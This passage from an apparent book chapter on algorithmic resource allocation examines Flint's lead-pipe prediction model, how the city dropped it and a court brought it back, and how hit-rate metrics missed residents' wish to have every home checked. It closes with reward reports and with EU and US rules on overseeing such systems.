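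Greece's data protection authority can investigate government systems. According to Computer Weekly, it spent two years examining two other programmes after civil society groups and an academic asked it to, and then imposed a penalty. Outsiders can request such an investigation only if they know that a system exists. In January 2026, Greece still had no public register of the AI systems its authorities use. That month, the European AI & Society Fund gave the digital rights group Homo Digitalis a grant to create the first one.

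### Finding lead pipes in Flint

Flint residents had more power over an algorithm than travellers to Greece did, though they used that power partly to resist the algorithm. In April 2014, a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials didn't treat the water properly, so it corroded old pipes and lead got into people's drinking water. In 2016, the city began replacing lead and galvanised steel service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main.

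Nobody knew which homes had these pipes. The city had more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, many of them wrong or incomplete. Digging up a line and replacing it cost about $5,000, and a dig that found safe copper still cost about $2,500.

A team from several universities built a learning system to help, which Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues describe in *ActiveRemediation* (2018). It repeated four steps:

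1. A model estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe from its age, value and location, the city's records and the results of earlier digs.
2. The system chose some homes for a cheap inspection, favouring those where the model was most uncertain. A truck dug a small hole with a water jet and a vacuum hose, for as little as $250.
3. It recommended sending replacement crews to the homes with the highest estimated risk.
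4. The team added the new results to the data and updated the model.

The second step is active learning, the approach the IRS tested for its research audits. It is closely related to bandit algorithms, which also factor in the immediate reward from each choice. Flint used inspections mainly to learn and replacements to act on what the model had learned.

The goal was to replace as many hazardous pipes as possible with a limited budget. Abernethy and colleagues measured this by the cost of each successful replacement:

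cost = ($250 × inspections + $2,500 × unneeded digs + $5,000 × replacements) / replacements

If 770 of 1,000 homes have hazardous pipes, digging at all 1,000 without inspection costs $5,747 per successful replacement. Inspecting every home and digging only where the pipe is hazardous costs $5,325.

The inspections also corrected a bias. The first crews went to homes that seemed likely to have lead, so their results made the problem look worse than it was across the city. In November 2016, the team estimated that between 20,600 and 37,100 homes would need new pipes. A project summary from the EPA (2025), the US environmental regulator, gives a far lower final number of 10,529 replacements.

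### Why the share of digs that found lead collapsed

Crews checked 8,833 homes by the end of 2017 and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of 70%. The figures come from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of an article from *The Atlantic*. The programme's manager said the rate was well above 80% in the last months of 2017.

This success was not entirely due to the algorithm. Abernethy and colleagues write that they had wide discretion over inspections but less influence over which homes got new pipes, because those decisions were more political. At first, officials selected 200 homes without the model, using signs such as high lead levels in the water, and 165 of the first 171 digs found lead.

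The city then hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, under a $5 million contract signed on 28 December 2017. AECOM set the model's predictions aside. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said in a court declaration that he emailed the firm's project manager five times between January and May 2018 and got no reply. The manager told *The Atlantic* that AECOM had only a map of the predictions, but Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address.

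By mid-December 2018, crews had checked another 10,531 homes and found hazardous pipes at 1,567, a hit rate of 15%. Dropping the model was only one cause of the low rate. Mayor Karen Weaver had asked crews to work in every ward, and later to dig at every house on selected blocks. There were also fewer hazardous pipes left to find.

The results by ward give better evidence that crews were digging in the wrong places. The model had predicted that about 80% of digs in the Fifth Ward would find lead. Between January and August 2018, AECOM's crews dug at only 163 homes there and found lead at 156 (96%). In the Second Ward, where the model predicted little lead, they dug at 1,220 homes and found it at 46 (4%). Running out of lead pipes can't explain why crews dug at so few homes in the ward where almost every dig found one.

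### How the model came back

A March 2017 settlement already required the city to replace the pipes. It resolved a lawsuit brought by a group of pastors, a resident named Melissa Mays, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). When the hit rate fell, NRDC argued in court that the city was no longer removing lead as quickly as possible. The state, which was paying for the work, also threatened to suspend payments.

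The parties agreed to bring the model back in early 2019. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the new terms required the city to start with up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have hazardous pipes, and to report its progress and spending every month. The court adopted the change, and the final priority list had about 4,000 homes.

By October 2020, crews had dug at 26,106 homes and replaced pipes at 9,736, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). Subtracting the totals for the end of 2018 shows that crews replaced pipes at about 29% of the homes where they dug after 2018, roughly double the rate under AECOM's first plan. This is approximate because the two sources may have counted digs differently and the later figure includes homes outside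 the priority list.

The model probably still overestimated how many homes had hazardous pipes. Schwartz estimated in a court filing during the dispute that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had them. The EPA's total implies that crews replaced only about 4,300 from 2018 onwards, including those they had already found that year. Some of the gap may come from empty homes, residents who refused a dig, or pipes paid for from other funds. The model had nonetheless proved good at ranking homes, which doesn't require an accurate total.

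### What the hit rate left out

Many residents wanted to know for certain that their own pipes were safe. Weaver recalled people telling her, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." AECOM's manager said people wouldn't trust a computer model in place of a dig.

This was a reasonable demand in a city where officials had already let lead into the water, but the researchers' measure gave it almost no weight. Abernethy and colleagues describe a dig that finds copper as "effectively wasted money", apart from the information it provides, though that information could be the main benefit to the family in that house.

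A pastor who was suing the city disagreed, saying the number of pipes removed mattered, not the number of holes. Both goals were legitimate, and the city could serve both by changing the order of the work. Suppose 1,000 of 4,000 homes have lead pipes and crews can check 1,000 homes a month. If crews start with the homes that have lead, those families wait an average of two weeks. If crews choose the order at random, the same families wait an average of two months. Either way, crews check every home within four months, and 25% of digs find lead.

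The hit rate is useful early on, when it shows whether crews are starting in the right places. Once the city has promised to check every home, the final hit rate depends only on how many homes had lead. A better reward would count how long families with lead pipes wait, with a check of every home as a constraint.

The settlement eventually worked much like this. It first required checks at 18,000 homes, and the parties later extended it to all of the estimated 28,400 eligible ones. In 2020, the city tried to skip almost all of 180 homes in two newer neighbourhoods because it thought they were unlikely to have lead. But the city's records were incomplete, the model predicted hazardous pipes at 48 of the homes, and three of eight earlier digs there had found some. Judge David Lawson ruled that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority". He ordered the city to check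 the homes, though residents could refuse a dig.

Doing the riskiest homes first also had a drawback. CBS News reports that it stopped crews from working systematically through neighbourhoods, although the city had to check every pipe anyway. An NRDC lawyer blamed the city's poor management instead. Both explanations could be right, because travel between scattered homes takes time, and the city also didn't know how many owners had refused a dig or how many homes its contractors had missed.

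The model could not fix those problems. The city repeatedly missed deadlines, and the court held it in contempt in March 2024. The state then took over, and the ACLU of Michigan's *Safe Water for the People of Flint* reports that the last required work was finished in June 2025.

Residents had real influence in Flint, but through the mayor and a long lawsuit rather than any procedure for questioning the algorithm. Resident Arthur Woodson complained at a 2019 council meeting that people had never been able to speak to AECOM (Water Online, 2019). If the researchers and the city had asked residents in 2016 what a successful programme would look like, they might have learned much earlier that the goal included checking every home.

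### Reward reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document, the reward report, for recording and revisiting such decisions. In it, designers explain what the system optimises, why they chose that objective and how they will tell if it is causing harm. They also record who is responsible for the system and who can influence it. They update the report as the system changes and keep a log of earlier versions.

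Other common documents, such as "model cards", describe a model at one point in time. That is often not enough for a system that keeps learning, because the people it serves may change their behaviour, or the organisation may discover that the reward was a poor proxy for its goal.

A report on SAHELI might have stated in 2022 that the choice of reward was based on the assumption that more listening would improve mothers' health. It could have set a date for testing the assumption and named the people who would decide what to do if the test failed. A later entry would have recorded that listening rose in the 2024 cohort with no detectable benefit. ARMMAN would then have had to explain why it was keeping or changing the reward.

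In Flint, a report might have listed residents not knowing whether their pipes were safe as a harm that the hit rate would not measure. It could also have required AECOM to explain why it dropped the model.

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. No public agency is known to have published a reward report for a system that allocates a scarce resource. Eva's designers published much of the same information in their papers, but only after the tourist season had ended, too late for anyone to use it to change the system.

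A report is also useful only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. The low hit rate in Flint was public by the end of 2018, and the researchers had been offering their predictions all year. The city changed its approach only when it faced a court case and the possible loss of state money.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act would probably class a system like Eva as high-risk, because its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the health risk posed by people entering a member state. The list also includes public bodies' use of AI to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

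Once the duties apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and ensure that people can oversee and stop the systems. Providers of systems that keep learning will also have to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the data the system learns from next. People significantly affected by a decision will often have a right to an explanation.

The Act covers the reward directly in one place, where it requires the technical documentation to state what the system "is designed to optimise for". But this documentation is for regulators, not the public, and high-risk border systems go in a part of the EU database that the public can't search.

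The Act regulates changes to the reward less closely. A provider must record relevant changes, but it needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". This is an unplanned change that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes that a learning system makes to itself don't count if the provider described them in advance.

If Greece had switched from counting infections to weighting each one by how many people the traveller was likely to infect, the system's purpose would still have been to decide whom to test. The change might therefore not have triggered a new assessment, even though it could have moved thousands of tests from one country's travellers to another's. A regulator could take a stricter view, since the duties haven't yet applied to a real case.

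EU data protection law allows a member state to authorise fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, but the state must provide safeguards. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Stress Test on the Right to Protection* lists these as the right to have a person intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. The article argues that Greece failed to provide them when it allowed automatic refusals of permits to leave home during lockdown. It is less clear whether being picked for a COVID-19 test, then isolating for a day or two, affects someone significantly enough to trigger the same rights.

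The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place.

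The memorandum has no rules specific to the reward. An agency must describe a system's purpose and expected benefits, and must monitor the system for changes after deployment. A new reward would be such a change, but the agency wouldn't need outside approval for it. Agencies can also waive the safeguards in some cases, and limited pilots can be exempt. That exemption could matter at the IRS, where officials described their new way of choosing research audits as a pilot several years after it began.

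These rules apply only to federal agencies, so they would not have covered Flint's decision to stop using its model.
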